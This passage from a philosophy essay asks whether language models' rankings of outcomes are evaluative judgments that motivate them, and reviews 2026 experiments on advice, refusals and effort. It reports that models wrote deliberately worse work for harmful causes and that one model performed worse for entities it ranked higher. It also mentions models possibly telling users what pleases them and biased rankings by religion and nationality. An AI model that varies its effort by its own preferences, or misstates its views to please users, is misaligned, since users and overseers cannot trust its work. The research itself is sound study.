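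The best evidence for goals comes from agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. A coding agent divides a job into parts, writes and tests the code, and revises its plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that it wants the program to work. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Such agents consider their goals even when deciding which new observations to attend to.

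Goldstein and Levinstein's reservations include that a coding agent's goal comes from the user's prompt and that each session starts from a blank slate. They think the most serious problem is that a small change in the prompt can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model might pursue one constant goal across all sessions, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe.

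If the model's constant goal is to please users, it may pick the 1,000 people because users like that answer. Its choice would then be insincere, or at least wouldn't show what it thinks of the people or the museum. If each session is a separate agent, it is unclear whose ranking the researchers have measured.

### Quasi-judgments

David Chalmers says that a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behavior as that of someone who believes it, and quasi-desires something if we can interpret its behavior as that of someone who wants it. This is the interpretationist's test, but Chalmers leaves open whether passing it is enough for real belief or desire. He argues that models are "at least quasi-agents", according to *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), Bay Area Science's announcement of a lecture he gave.

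*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that one could also say ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the person it is talking to, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like one of degree. Lederman and Mahowald's answer about ELIZA works here too. Being able to apply a description to a program doesn't make it a good explanation of what the program does.

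The "quasi-" prefix creates a problem for the dispute about motivation, because internalism is a thesis about judgments and implies nothing about quasi-judgments. Suppose a model quasi-judges that saving the people is better but has no quasi-desire to save them. This refutes internalism only if the quasi-judgment is also a real judgment, and Chalmers's terminology leaves that open.

### The chat game

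In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) adopts an interpretationist approach to give models the benefit of the doubt, and still concludes that they want almost nothing. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When he asked further questions, it said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that the bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan who wants to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. The same reasoning supports ascribing millions of other beliefs.

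He doesn't think it supports ascribing a desire to inform or advise anyone, because a model has no needs that doing so could satisfy. But some desire has to explain why a model answers at all. On the simplest interpretation, a chess computer moves its bishop because it wants to play chess. Frankish argues that a model similarly wants to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player has to reply to text as a cooperative human would. Any other desires it has are means to this one. He concludes that models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they believe a great deal and want very little.

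On this account, a model picks the 1,000 people because it wants to play the chat game and believes that picking them is a good move. It may believe this because it also believes that saving them is better, just as it said "Berdychiv" because it believed that Balzac was married there. The model would then be much like the agent externalists describe, with an evaluative belief but no corresponding desire.

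Frankish also considers interpreting the model's beliefs as beliefs about sentences, for instance that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is something one can say when the game calls for truth. He suspects that the two interpretations predict the same responses and only describe the same pattern differently. The choice between them may not matter for claims about Balzac, but it does for claims about values, because someone who believes only that "saving lives is better" is an acceptable thing to say hasn't judged that anything is better. They are using "better" in what Hare called the inverted-commas sense.

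Frankish's argument from needs is not very strong, since a chess computer has no needs either and he still grants it a desire. His argument from simplicity is better, but the number of desires in the simplest interpretation depends on how much behavior it has to explain. He grants people more desires because their talk is connected with everything else they do, and he was writing about programs that only produced text for a user to read. Coding agents also change files and run tests. A desire to do what the user asks might explain most of this, but it would not easily explain a model that worked harder for better outcomes when its instructions were otherwise the same.

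### Answers without a speaker

Other skeptics deny that a model's answers express anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if certain intentions lay behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that prints "A" has not said that A is better, and researchers can't treat its ranking as a set of sincere statements. That alone wouldn't show that the model has no attitudes. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French still has beliefs, even if we doubt that the sentences mean anything when read this way.

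*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that outputs can be meaningful, and true or false, because of what the designers intended, just as a precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that this explanation is general enough. If one team built a network to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same network as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second network produced meaningful text. A thermometer also doesn't judge that it is warm, so designers' intentions are not enough for judgment even if they are enough for meaning.

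Lederman and Mahowald also develop a position, bibliotechnism, on which a model's answers have meaning but the model has no attitudes. It treats a model as a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because the author's original word did. New sentences can inherit meaning too. If a program changes the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and prints "Plato was born in 1564", the new sentence is false but meaningful, although nobody ever thought it. Similarly, a model might be the first to compare 1,000 lives with a particular museum, and its verdict could still come entirely from other people's opinions.

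Invented names are harder for bibliotechnists to explain. When Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4 to give true facts about a historical figure under a made-up name, it described the life of "Marion Starlight", who is recognizably Robespierre. Nobody had used this name for him before, and on a standard theory, introducing a new name requires an intention. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though they have some sympathy with the reply that the new name doesn't refer to anyone. Even if GPT-4 did intend to refer to Robespierre, we would learn little about its values from that, since a clerk can intend to give every file a code name without caring what is in the files.

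Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, understands exchanges with chatbots as make-believe. On this view, "The model judges A better than B" is like "Sherlock Holmes judges Moriarty dangerous", which is true in the stories though Holmes doesn't exist. A character can also have motives in the story, but these would be difficult to test for. If a novel includes a school essay that the heroine is said to have worked hard on, the essay's quality still depends on the novelist. So if a model writes equally good essays for the people and for the museum, the assistant in the story might still care about the people.

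### Whose ranking is it?

In "the model judges A better than B", the phrase "the model" is ambiguous. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates from earlier work, including the underlying network, one instance of it with a particular conversation history, and the network while it plays a particular persona. Frankish rules out the model as an abstract design, which can't cause anything, and provisionally chooses a physical copy running on a server. Chalmers prefers a virtual entity that lasts as long as a conversation and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains his view with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines around the world may keep the cart running, but it is still one cart that the customer can rely on.

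| Whose judgment | What "the model judges A better than B" means | What to expect of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The network's | The network has this judgment in every conversation | It stays the same whichever character answers |
| The persona's | The assistant judges A better, though other characters may not | It holds whenever the assistant is sincere, and may change with the character |
| One conversation's | The interlocutor in this conversation judges A better | It may differ in other conversations |
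| Nobody's | The sentence is false, or true only in make-believe | It describes a pattern in text |

Trhlik and colleagues found that rankings shifted between a school essay and a video script. This is a problem for the view that the rankings are the network's own judgments. It is less of a problem if the judgments belong to the assistant persona, because the assistant may have been writing on someone else's behalf rather than giving its own view.

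Ascribing judgments to single conversations raises a different problem. Researchers fit elicited utilities to answers from thousands of separate prompts. If each prompt produces a new agent, the result resembles an opinion poll more than one person's ranking, and an experiment that elicits the ranking in one conversation and requests the essay in another compares different agents. One agent's choice is still good evidence of what the next would have chosen, because they all start from the same network. But when Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, continued from that point in several independent copies, and compared the copies' beliefs, they found that beliefs change meaningfully during reasoning. The belief of one instance can therefore differ from that of the underlying model, so a researcher who wants to know whether a judgment motivates the agent that made it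 should ask for the judgment and the essay in the same conversation.

### A ranking that guides nothing

Suppose a model always ranks the 1,000 people above the museum, but the ranking has no effect on anything else it does. If we ascribe desires by making sense of behavior as a whole, we have little reason to call this ranking a desire. If the model had the desire, we would expect it to write better essays, persist longer and choose differently when something depended on its choices, but it does none of these. One failed prediction would prove little, since the model might already write as well as it can, whatever it wants.

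The ranking could still be a judgment, depending on what else the model wants. If the model wants to give users good advice, the belief that saving the people is better should affect its advice, even if it doesn't care whether anyone is saved. That would fit Slama, Souly and colleagues' finding that models' preferences predict their advice more reliably than they predict their performance. An externalist could accept such a ranking as a judgment without a matching desire, and would say that an interpreter who refused to was assuming internalism.

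If the ranking doesn't even affect the model's advice, there is less reason to call it a judgment. Frankish borrowed his question about Balzac from Dennett, who remembered a line in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* about Balzac's marriage in "Berditchev". Dennett wrote that he would bet on the sentence in a quiz show, though without much conviction. He called this attitude to a sentence an opinion, to distinguish it from belief. A ranking that appears only when a researcher asks the model to choose between lettered options is at most an opinion in this sense, and internalists have no reason to expect it to motivate anything.

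## What does each view predict when a model ranks outcomes?

If a model's ranking expresses an evaluative judgment, so that the model really takes saving the 1,000 people to be better than funding the museum, internalists and externalists should make different predictions about it. Almost everything they have written is about people, so most of the predictions below are reconstructions. The main exception is the prediction about changes of mind, because Michael Smith said what he expects when people change their minds, at least if they are good and strong-willed.

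### Four tests

A researcher could put four questions to the model's behavior:

- Advice: does the model recommend the outcome it ranks higher?
- Effort: does it work better when the higher-ranked outcome is the prize?
- Change: if argument alone alters the ranking, does the model's behavior follow?
- Separation: can the ranking and the model's pursuit of outcomes be altered independently?

Advice is the easiest behavior to test. The researcher tells the model that a foundation can fund only one of two projects and asks which one the foundation should choose.

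Measuring effort requires an incentive test, such as the essay competition. The test can measure persistence as well as the quality of the work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. They excluded refusals so that objections to a recipient wouldn't count as low effort. They also asked the models to rate each donation from 0 to 100, where 100 meant strongly liking the outcome and wanting it to happen. These ratings measure desire, whereas a test of internalism would need ratings of how good each donation would be.

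To test Change, the researcher needs an argument about value that doesn't add facts about how many lives the museum would save. She could argue, for example, that a collection people will enjoy for centuries matters more than some extra years for 1,000 people. If she instead tells the model that the museum's profits pay for a hospital that will save 5,000 people, it may rank the museum higher and write better essays for it, but so would anyone who simply wants lives saved. She also has to check that the model's judgment has changed and that it isn't just agreeing with her, perhaps by asking it about a library and a different group of patients.

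Separating a model's ranking of outcomes from its pursuit of them usually means intervening inside the model. Researchers can retrain it, or they can "steer" it by adding a pattern to its internal activity while it answers. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes work by Gilg and colleagues that used steering to change which tasks a model chose. He also warns that an internal state that looks evaluative could be either a desire or a belief about value, such as the belief that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000. If researchers could remove a model's pursuit of an outcome without changing its ranking, they would have some reason to think the ranking was only a belief.

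### What each view expects

In the table, "required" means that the opposite result would refute the view, given several assumptions discussed below. "Expected" means that the result would be natural, but its absence would not refute the view. The rows for non-cognitivism (the view that evaluative judgments are desire-like attitudes) and for besires describe their unconditional versions.

| View | Advice | Effort | Change | Separation |
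|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional internalism | Expected | Required | New motive required | The ranking can't outlast all motivation |
| Conditional internalism | Expected | Required if the model is rational or normal | New motive required on the same condition | Possible only if the model is irrational or abnormal |
| Deferred internalism | Expected | Not required | Not required | Possible |
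| Non-cognitivism | Expected | Required | New motive required | The ranking can't outlast all motivation |
| Besire view | Expected | Required | New motive required | Impossible in either direction for the state itself |
| Humean externalism, no general desire | Expected if the model wants to advise well | Depends on its particular desires | Depends on its particular desires | Possible in either direction |
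| Humean externalism, with a general desire to promote the good | Expected | Expected | Expected | Possible in either direction |

Unconditional internalism is the simple version of the thesis. Extended to outcomes, it implies that a model that judges the people better than the museum has some motive to choose them over it. The original essay competition doesn't test this, because the model never faces that choice. Half of the prompts offer the people or nothing, and the other half offer the museum or nothing. The model could be motivated in both cases, and simple internalism doesn't imply that the better prize must motivate it more. To fix this, the researcher can have the sponsor pay for the people if the essay wins and for the museum if it loses, and swap the two in the other half of the prompts, so that every essay helps to decide between the two outcomes.

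In a clean failure of effort, the model would judge the people to be better and the assumptions would all hold, but it would have no tendency at all to write better when that would help them. Unconditional internalists must say this can't happen. On Change, they require a new judgment to bring a new motive, but the old motive can remain. A man who concludes that golf is a waste of time may still want to play. On Separation, they rule out a ranking that survives the loss of all motivation. They can accept motivation without a ranking, since wanting something doesn't require judging it good.

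Conditional internalists make the same predictions for a model that meets their condition, and none for a model that doesn't. They allow for a clean failure of effort, because they can take it as a sign of irrationality or abnormal functioning. To keep this from becoming an excuse, the researcher should check separately whether the model meets the condition. If the condition is practical rationality, she could see whether the model acts on its conclusions elsewhere. A coding agent that decides a test would expose a bug, and then runs the test, is at least not generally indifferent to its conclusions. Conditional internalists can easily explain away separation, because they can compare a model that researchers have altered internally to a patient with a brain injury.

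Deferred internalism is compatible with any behavior from a single model. A model learned the word "better" from the writing of people who are often motivated by their judgments, so on the communal version it could make real judgments without ever being motivated by them. Even if the relevant community consisted of models, this would still be true of any one of them. Some deferred internalists would also accept that a judge makes real judgments if it was motivated at an earlier time, and an experiment on a finished model can't rule out earlier motivation.

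Non-cognitivists expect the same behavior as unconditional internalists. If a model printed "A is better" but had no desire-like attitude towards A, they would say it hadn't made the judgment. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard make an exception for abnormal psychology, so their versions of non-cognitivism belong with conditional internalism.

The besire view makes the strongest prediction about Separation. If one state both ranks the outcomes and drives the model towards them, changing that state should change both the ranking and the pursuit, whichever one researchers set out to alter. The model might still help the patients for another reason, such as a user's request, so researchers would have to look at what the state itself contributes. A weaker besire view, on which the state can lose one of these roles and keep the other, allows for Separation and for a failure of effort without a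 failure of understanding. Anti-Humeans like McDowell trace failures of motivation to failures of understanding, so they can predict that a model that isn't moved to help should also be missing something about the patients' situation. Researchers could look for this in its answers to other questions.

Humean externalists predict that a model's effort depends on its desires. If it wants only to satisfy the user, its essays should be equally good whichever outcome is at stake. If it wants lives saved for their own sake, it should write better essays when lives are at stake than when the museum is, even after an argument persuades it that the museum is more valuable.

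Adding a general desire to promote the good changes these predictions. In people, this desire might resemble the desire to be moral that Svavarsdóttir describes, or the concern to justify one's conduct from an impartial standpoint that Peter Railton has proposed. A model with this desire should behave as unconditional internalists expect on Advice, Effort and Change. The difference shows up only in Separation, where removing the general desire could leave all of the model's rankings in place but eliminate the extra effort that depended on them.

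*Change* therefore distinguishes two kinds of externalist from each other better than it distinguishes externalists from internalists. Internalists and externalists both try to explain why people's motivation follows their changes of mind, so neither would be surprised to find the same thing in a model.

Externalism by itself is compatible with either result of the Effort test, so to make a prediction, an externalist has to say in advance which desires the model has. Training offers some evidence about those desires. Betley and colleagues are willing to use a developer's published account of a model's character when they attribute values to the model, and they note that Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers how Claude should pursue moral values. An externalist might infer that Claude has a general desire to promote the good. If Claude failed the Effort test, that would count against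 this hypothesis, but not against externalism.

Researchers can also compare rival desires as explanations of a model's choices. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. They separately asked the models to rate each activity on how much they liked it and how good it would be for the user, then checked which rating better predicted biased choices. The researcher with the museum could similarly ask her model which project the user would prefer.

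### Why advice is a weak test

When a model ranks the 1,000 people above the museum, it produces a sentence or a letter that favors the people, and it does much the same when it advises a foundation. "Saving the people is better" and "You should save the people" may be two ways of giving the same verdict, so a model that says both has been consistent but hasn't shown that it is motivated to save anyone.

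People often give advice without caring about the result. A waiter can recommend the fish to a stranger because he was asked what is good, without wanting the stranger to eat it. Patrick, Svavarsdóttir's amoralist, could tell a friend that she ought to help the victims of persecution just because he wants to answer her truthfully. Chat models are trained extensively to answer questions, so every view in the table is compatible with a model giving good advice.

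Advice that contradicts the ranking would be more informative. If the model ranks the people higher but tells the foundation to choose the museum, the ranking probably wasn't its considered judgment. Advice is therefore useful mainly for checking whether the ranking was sincere before the researcher spends money on essays.

In a stronger version, the model's answer would affect an outcome without being a judgment of it. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate, as accurately as possible, how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts swapped the causes. An estimate such as "41 million" doesn't rank the causes, so if it shifts when they are swapped, the model isn't merely restating its ranking. But the shift might come from a wish to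 please the user. One of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted the money to go to the good cause.

### What has to be true before a test counts

Five assumptions stand between a view in the table and the behavior of a particular model:

1. The answer that gives the ranking is sincere.
2. The model believes that its work affects the outcome.
3. It is able to do better than it otherwise would.
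4. A stronger motive, such as one from its training to be helpful, doesn't swamp the pull of the outcome.
5. Internalism covers judgments about outcomes as well as judgments about acts.

Sincerity is hard to establish without begging the question. A researcher can't treat a model's ranking as insincere just because the ranking doesn't motivate the model, so she has to rely on other signs, such as whether the ranking stays the same across wordings and whether the model gives reasons for it.

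The assumption that the model believes its actions can bring about the outcome is easy to overlook. Externalists cite people who judge an act right but seem unmoved to do it when they think they can't possibly succeed. A model may be in a similar position. Zhou and Ackerman's essay prompt states that a sponsor will fund an intervention if the essay wins, such as one in which 1,000 people "are saved from terminal illness". A model that knows about essay prizes has reason to doubt this, and the sponsor does not exist. The bitcoin task is more believable because the model can look up the recipient's address and the wallet's balance. Researchers could ask the model how likely it thinks the payment is, but the question might make it suspect a test.

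To find out whether a model can do better, Zhou and Ackerman used some prompts that urged it to try hard, and blind judges usually preferred the resulting work. Essay quality can still be a poor measure of effort, because a model may plan longer or revise a paragraph twice and end up with an essay that is no better. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when motivating prompts had a positive effect, they increased effort more than overall performance. Counting repeated attempts at a transfer avoids the problem with essays, because a model can almost always try once more.

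In the original essay competition, a model's training to be helpful and its concern for the people both favor a good essay, so one would expect the two motives to add up. The concern is swamped only if helpfulness alone already gets the model's best work. When winning would fund the museum and losing would save the people, however, the motives conflict, and the training to be helpful may well prevail. Only a much stronger internalism, on which a judgment always produces the strongest motive, could do without the assumption that the concern isn't swamped, and contemporary philosophers generally reject that view.

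The assumption about outcomes is the most problematic. A model may think it better that the people are saved and also think that it ought to work equally hard for every user. Internalism about acts then implies that it has some motive to write equally good essays, so an internalist could expect no difference in quality. The researcher can reduce this problem by asking the model, before the competition, whether it would be right to try harder when lives are at stake.

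### The essay competition under two views

Take the improved competition, in which winning leads to one outcome and losing to the other. An unconditional internalist who accepts the five assumptions can derive a prediction as follows:

1. The model sincerely judges that saving the people is better than funding the museum.
2. So it has some motive to bring about the people's rescue instead of the museum's funding.
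3. It believes that a better essay is more likely to win.
4. So it has some motive to write well when winning would save the people, and to write badly when winning would fund the museum.
5. It can vary the quality of its essays, and no stronger motive stops it from doing so.
6. So the essays that would save the people by winning are better on average.

Let d be the average difference in quality. Suppose that essay quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that judges always recognize the better essay. Then judges will prefer the essay written for the people with probability Φ(d / √2), by the same formula that turns elicited utilities into choices. If d is 0.2, they will prefer it in about 56 of 100 comparisons. With 1,000 pairs of essays, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the difference from 50% should be detectable.

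But the internalist's argument implies only that d is greater than zero, not that it is 0.2. If d is 0.02, judges will prefer the essay for the people about 50.6% of the time, and the researcher would need about 30,000 pairs to bring the margin of error down to the size of the effect. An experiment can put an upper limit on d but can't show that d is exactly zero.

A Humean externalist who doesn't ascribe to the model a general desire to promote the good accepts that it has made the judgment, but can't predict anything about d from that judgment alone. If the model wants the people to live, d is positive. If it wants only to do what the user asks, d is zero. If it has a peculiar attachment to museums, d is negative, even though it sincerely ranked the people higher.

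Suppose the judges see no difference. Unconditional internalists can say that the motive was too weak to detect or that one of the five assumptions was false. Perhaps the model didn't believe in the sponsor, or its answer wasn't a judgment. Externalists can say that the model judged the people better and didn't care, which is how they describe Patrick. They need the sincerity assumption as much as internalists do, because a model that made no judgment isn't an amoralist, just as a restaurant guide isn't. An externalist who had attributed to the model a general desire to promote the good would have to withdraw that claim or reject one of the other assumptions.

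An internalist could make her prediction easier to refute by naming a minimum d. If she claimed that a judgment this firm must produce a d of at least 0.2, an even split between the two outcomes across 1,000 pairs of essays would be good evidence against her. But simple internalism doesn't specify how strongly judgments motivate, so she would be defending an additional claim.

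## Do models act on the outcomes they rank higher?

In the 2026 experiments, models gave advice that closely followed their rankings, but most of them didn't work harder for the outcomes they ranked higher. The exceptions mainly involve newer models and outcomes that a model has probably learned to avoid.

| Test | Study | Basis of the ranking | Behavior measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Slama and colleagues | Which entity does more good | Recommended donations | Follow the ranking in all five models |
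| Advice | Slama and colleagues | Which entity does more good | Refusals to recommend | More frequent for lower-ranked entities in all five models |
| Effort | Zhou and Ackerman | Which outcome the model prefers | Quality of writing | No reliable difference in seven models |
| Effort | Slama and colleagues | Which entity does more good | Accuracy on reading questions | Tiny differences, in both directions |
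| Effort | Slama and colleagues | Which entity does more good | Success on multi-step tasks | No difference found, but the test was weak |
| Effort | Betley and colleagues | How much the model likes a donation | Attempts to send money | More attempts for better-liked recipients in three models |

### Advice and refusals

Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the most thorough test of Advice. They used five unnamed frontier models from two companies and 72 unnamed entities that a user might donate money to. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times, and the researchers turned the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single reply. The two methods gave nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 in every model.

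The researchers call these rankings preferences, but their prompt asks which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". The study therefore comes closer to eliciting evaluative judgments than most work on the subject.

In separate conversations, a user said he had won $1,000 in the lottery and asked which of two entities he should give it to. Although nobody had told the models to use their own rankings, their recommendations correlated with those rankings at between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

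These correlations are very little evidence of motivation, because recommending an entity comes close to repeating the verdict that it does more good. The $100,000 prompt includes an instruction to give more to "more useful" entities. The results are good evidence that the rankings are stable and that models apply them in new conversations.

Models often declined to recommend anyone, so in one version of the experiment the researchers resubmitted each question up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they had ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Pairing two low-ranked entities produced more refusals than the sum of their separate effects.

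The models' reasons for refusing changed too. Three of them called the donation a personal decision in 51% to 61% of their refusals about the lowest-ranked quarter of the entities, and in 96% to 99% of their refusals about the highest-ranked quarter.

A model that refuses a request isn't choosing between entities, so its refusals don't simply repeat its ranking. They could show some reluctance to help send money to a bad cause. But the low-ranked entities may also be the controversial ones, and a model that has learned to avoid controversy would refuse more often to discuss them, whatever it thought about where the money should go. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations and didn't establish causes.

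### Writing for a prize

The essay competition between the 1,000 people and the museum is a simplified version of Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, on four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving lives, classified by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was political policies. The rankings predicted nearly all of the choices left out of the fitting, and they almost always placed saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

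Some of the rankings would be alarming if models acted on them. In a post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese into English. In each trial, a model did the same task twice. Both prompts promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was selected as the best. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A typical prompt asked for an essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes, with the rescue of 60 giant pandas as the prize. Three other models compared the two pieces without knowing about the prizes.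 They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

Seven models, four tasks, four kinds of outcome and 75 pairs for each combination gave 8,400 comparisons. Excluding ties, the work for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The rate was 47.9% for translations and 53.8% for grant abstracts, with essays and failure reports in between, and the intervals for all four tasks included 50%.

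Zhou and Ackerman also tested each of the 28 combinations of model and task separately, and found no reliable advantage for the higher-ranked outcome in any of them. But these tests could easily have missed a moderate effect in one or two models. The judges declared ties in more than half of the comparisons, which left only 3,865 decided ones, or about 138 per combination. After the correction for testing 28 combinations at once, the higher-ranked outcome had to win roughly 63% of the decided comparisons in a combination for the result to count as positive.

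The combined figure is much better evidence. A win rate of 53.6% corresponds to a quality difference, d, of about 0.13 standard deviations, using the earlier formula for the essay competition. This result would refute an internalist who had predicted a d of at least 0.2 and accepted the test's other assumptions, but not one who had predicted only 0.05.

A simple internalist could still object that both prizes may motivate a model equally. Zhou and Ackerman partly answer this objection by also comparing work done for a prize with work done for a competition with nothing at stake. Work done for higher-utility prizes didn't win more often in that comparison either. Even the chance to save 1,000 human lives didn't lead to better writing than no prize. According to simple internalism, a model that judges it good to save 1,000 people should have a motive when those lives are at stake that it lacks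 when nothing is.

### Could the models have done better?

A null result means little if the models were already writing as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't recognize better work. To check for these problems, Zhou and Ackerman offered the same prize in every prompt, a healthcare program at a children's hospital, and ended half of the prompts with a plea for effort. For essays, the plea was to use "the maximum care and effort available to you". In another comparison, they described the model as either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task.

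| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first prompt | 95% interval | Text features that changed as judges liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plea for effort or none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 88.1% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 66.1% |
| Higher-ranked or lower-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 52.5% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | 40.7% |

The plea made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations. It improved the work by about one standard deviation on the scale used above, at least seven times the largest effect the better prize is likely to have had. Leaving out ties probably exaggerates both figures. The "world-class" role had a smaller effect, mostly on essays and grant abstracts.

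The last column of the table is based on 59 measurable features of the texts, such as length, variety of vocabulary and depth of argument. When models were asked to make an effort, nearly all of these features changed in the direction the judges preferred. When the reward was an outcome the models ranked higher, about half changed that way, as expected by chance.

Several other explanations for the null result also failed. The models had room to improve, since the plea for effort had easily beaten the ordinary work for the children's hospital, but work for higher-ranked outcomes was no better than that ordinary work, winning 48.6% of comparisons. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably bring more wins, and letting the models reason before they wrote the essays didn't help either.

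Zhou and Ackerman also tried mathematics and programming problems and found no reliable advantage for higher-ranked outcomes. Models solved 57.7% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench when working for a higher-ranked outcome, 59.5% for a lower-ranked one and 57.3% with no outcome attached. These results are weak evidence of whether models act on their rankings, though, because the models were apparently doing their best anyway. According to Ackerman's post, telling them to try very hard didn't improve their scores on LiveCodeBench or on two other standard tests.

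In the writing results, models tried harder when users asked them to, but not when lives depended on it. We would expect this if the models wanted to do what users ask and had no wish to save anyone. Zhou and Ackerman similarly think that paired choices don't reveal desires of the kind that move people and animals, and that seemingly misaligned rankings are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. In his post, Ackerman goes further and suggests assuming that models have no desires until there is evidence that they do.

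That default is hard to justify from this experiment, which tested one kind of reported preference in four writing tasks. A model that works harder when asked may well have a desire to do as it is told. The paper is more careful, allowing that models might pursue their preferences in other settings and noting that the latest frontier models were too expensive to test.

### Harmful causes

The models did write worse for harmful causes. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes they expected models to have learned to treat as harmful, such as research into bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups. After removing outright refusals, they compared the remaining work with work for a competition with no sponsor. The work for harmful causes won 40.5% of comparisons overall and 29.9% for grant abstracts, which were also about 20 words shorter.

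The researchers count this as a response to an external cue, since they picked the causes without consulting any model's ranking. But a model would almost certainly rank a bioweapons program below no program at all. An internalist could therefore say that she predicted the result, because the model makes less effort to bring about an outcome it judges to be bad.

The main experiment may show the same pattern. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps in utility, the work for the higher-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman attributes this entirely to political policies, and says the models seem to have written worse for policies they disliked but no better for those they favored. This explanation came after the fact and concerns only one of ten groups of comparisons, but it fits the results for harmful causes.

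Another explanation is that training has taught the models to refuse requests that mention bioweapons. If this training sometimes has only a partial effect, a model may write the essay but write it badly, without having any attitude to the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test a condition in which the sponsor funds the weapons only if the essay *loses*, which could distinguish the two explanations. In that condition, a model that wants to prevent the program should write better than usual, while one that is only reacting to the word "bioweapons" should still write worse.

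A reader of Ackerman's post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful causes had an effect in the same kind of prompt, and that models that reasoned before writing rarely expressed suspicion and much more often took the story at face value. The second reply is stronger. The effect of harmful causes shows that the models took in the sponsor's offer but not that they believed it, since a description of a massacre can upset someone who knows she is reading a novel.

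### Small differences in accuracy

Slama and colleagues tested Effort with BoolQ, a large set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A user said he was in a competition and would donate his $1,000 prize to a particular entity if he got the last question right. The researchers checked whether each model answered more accurately when the prize would go to an entity it had ranked higher.

Two of the five models did. They were more accurate for entities they ranked higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between an entity's score and accuracy. Two showed no relationship. The fifth, Model D, was slightly less accurate for entities it ranked higher. Its correlation of −0.24 on the main set of questions missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, but its correlation of −0.29 on a smaller set met it. The researchers had also decided beforehand that a positive result in two of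 the five models would be only weak evidence of a general pattern.

A correlation can be strong even when the effect is very small. In the model with the clearest pattern, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the lowest-ranked entities to 89.5% for the highest-ranked, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. These figures come from the preprint of a study that Slama and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Their revised abstract reports the same pattern, with accuracy differences below one percentage point.

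Because the ranking was about which entities do the most good, an unconditional internalist would expect the two positive results. An externalist would equally expect them from a model with a general desire to promote the good. The internalist has trouble explaining Model D, which did slightly worse for the entities it judged better. In a separate run that allowed refusals, Model D also refused to answer more often when a higher-ranked entity stood to gain.

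These differences may have nothing to do with motivation. The name of a hospital charity might affect how a model reads a passage about medicine, even if nobody gives the charity anything. Neither of the two kinds of control prompt mentions an entity. One contains only the passage and the question, and in the other the user needs the money to support his family. Testing a prompt in which the user works for the charity but the money goes elsewhere would show how much the name matters.

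The researchers also gave the models tasks that require several steps and tools such as web search: 53 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 computer security puzzles from Cybench. Each model worked for its five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked entities, and the researchers found no significant difference in performance. They warn that the test could have missed a small effect. If a model solved half of the tasks, the margin of error for the difference would be roughly 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench, which is too large to detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

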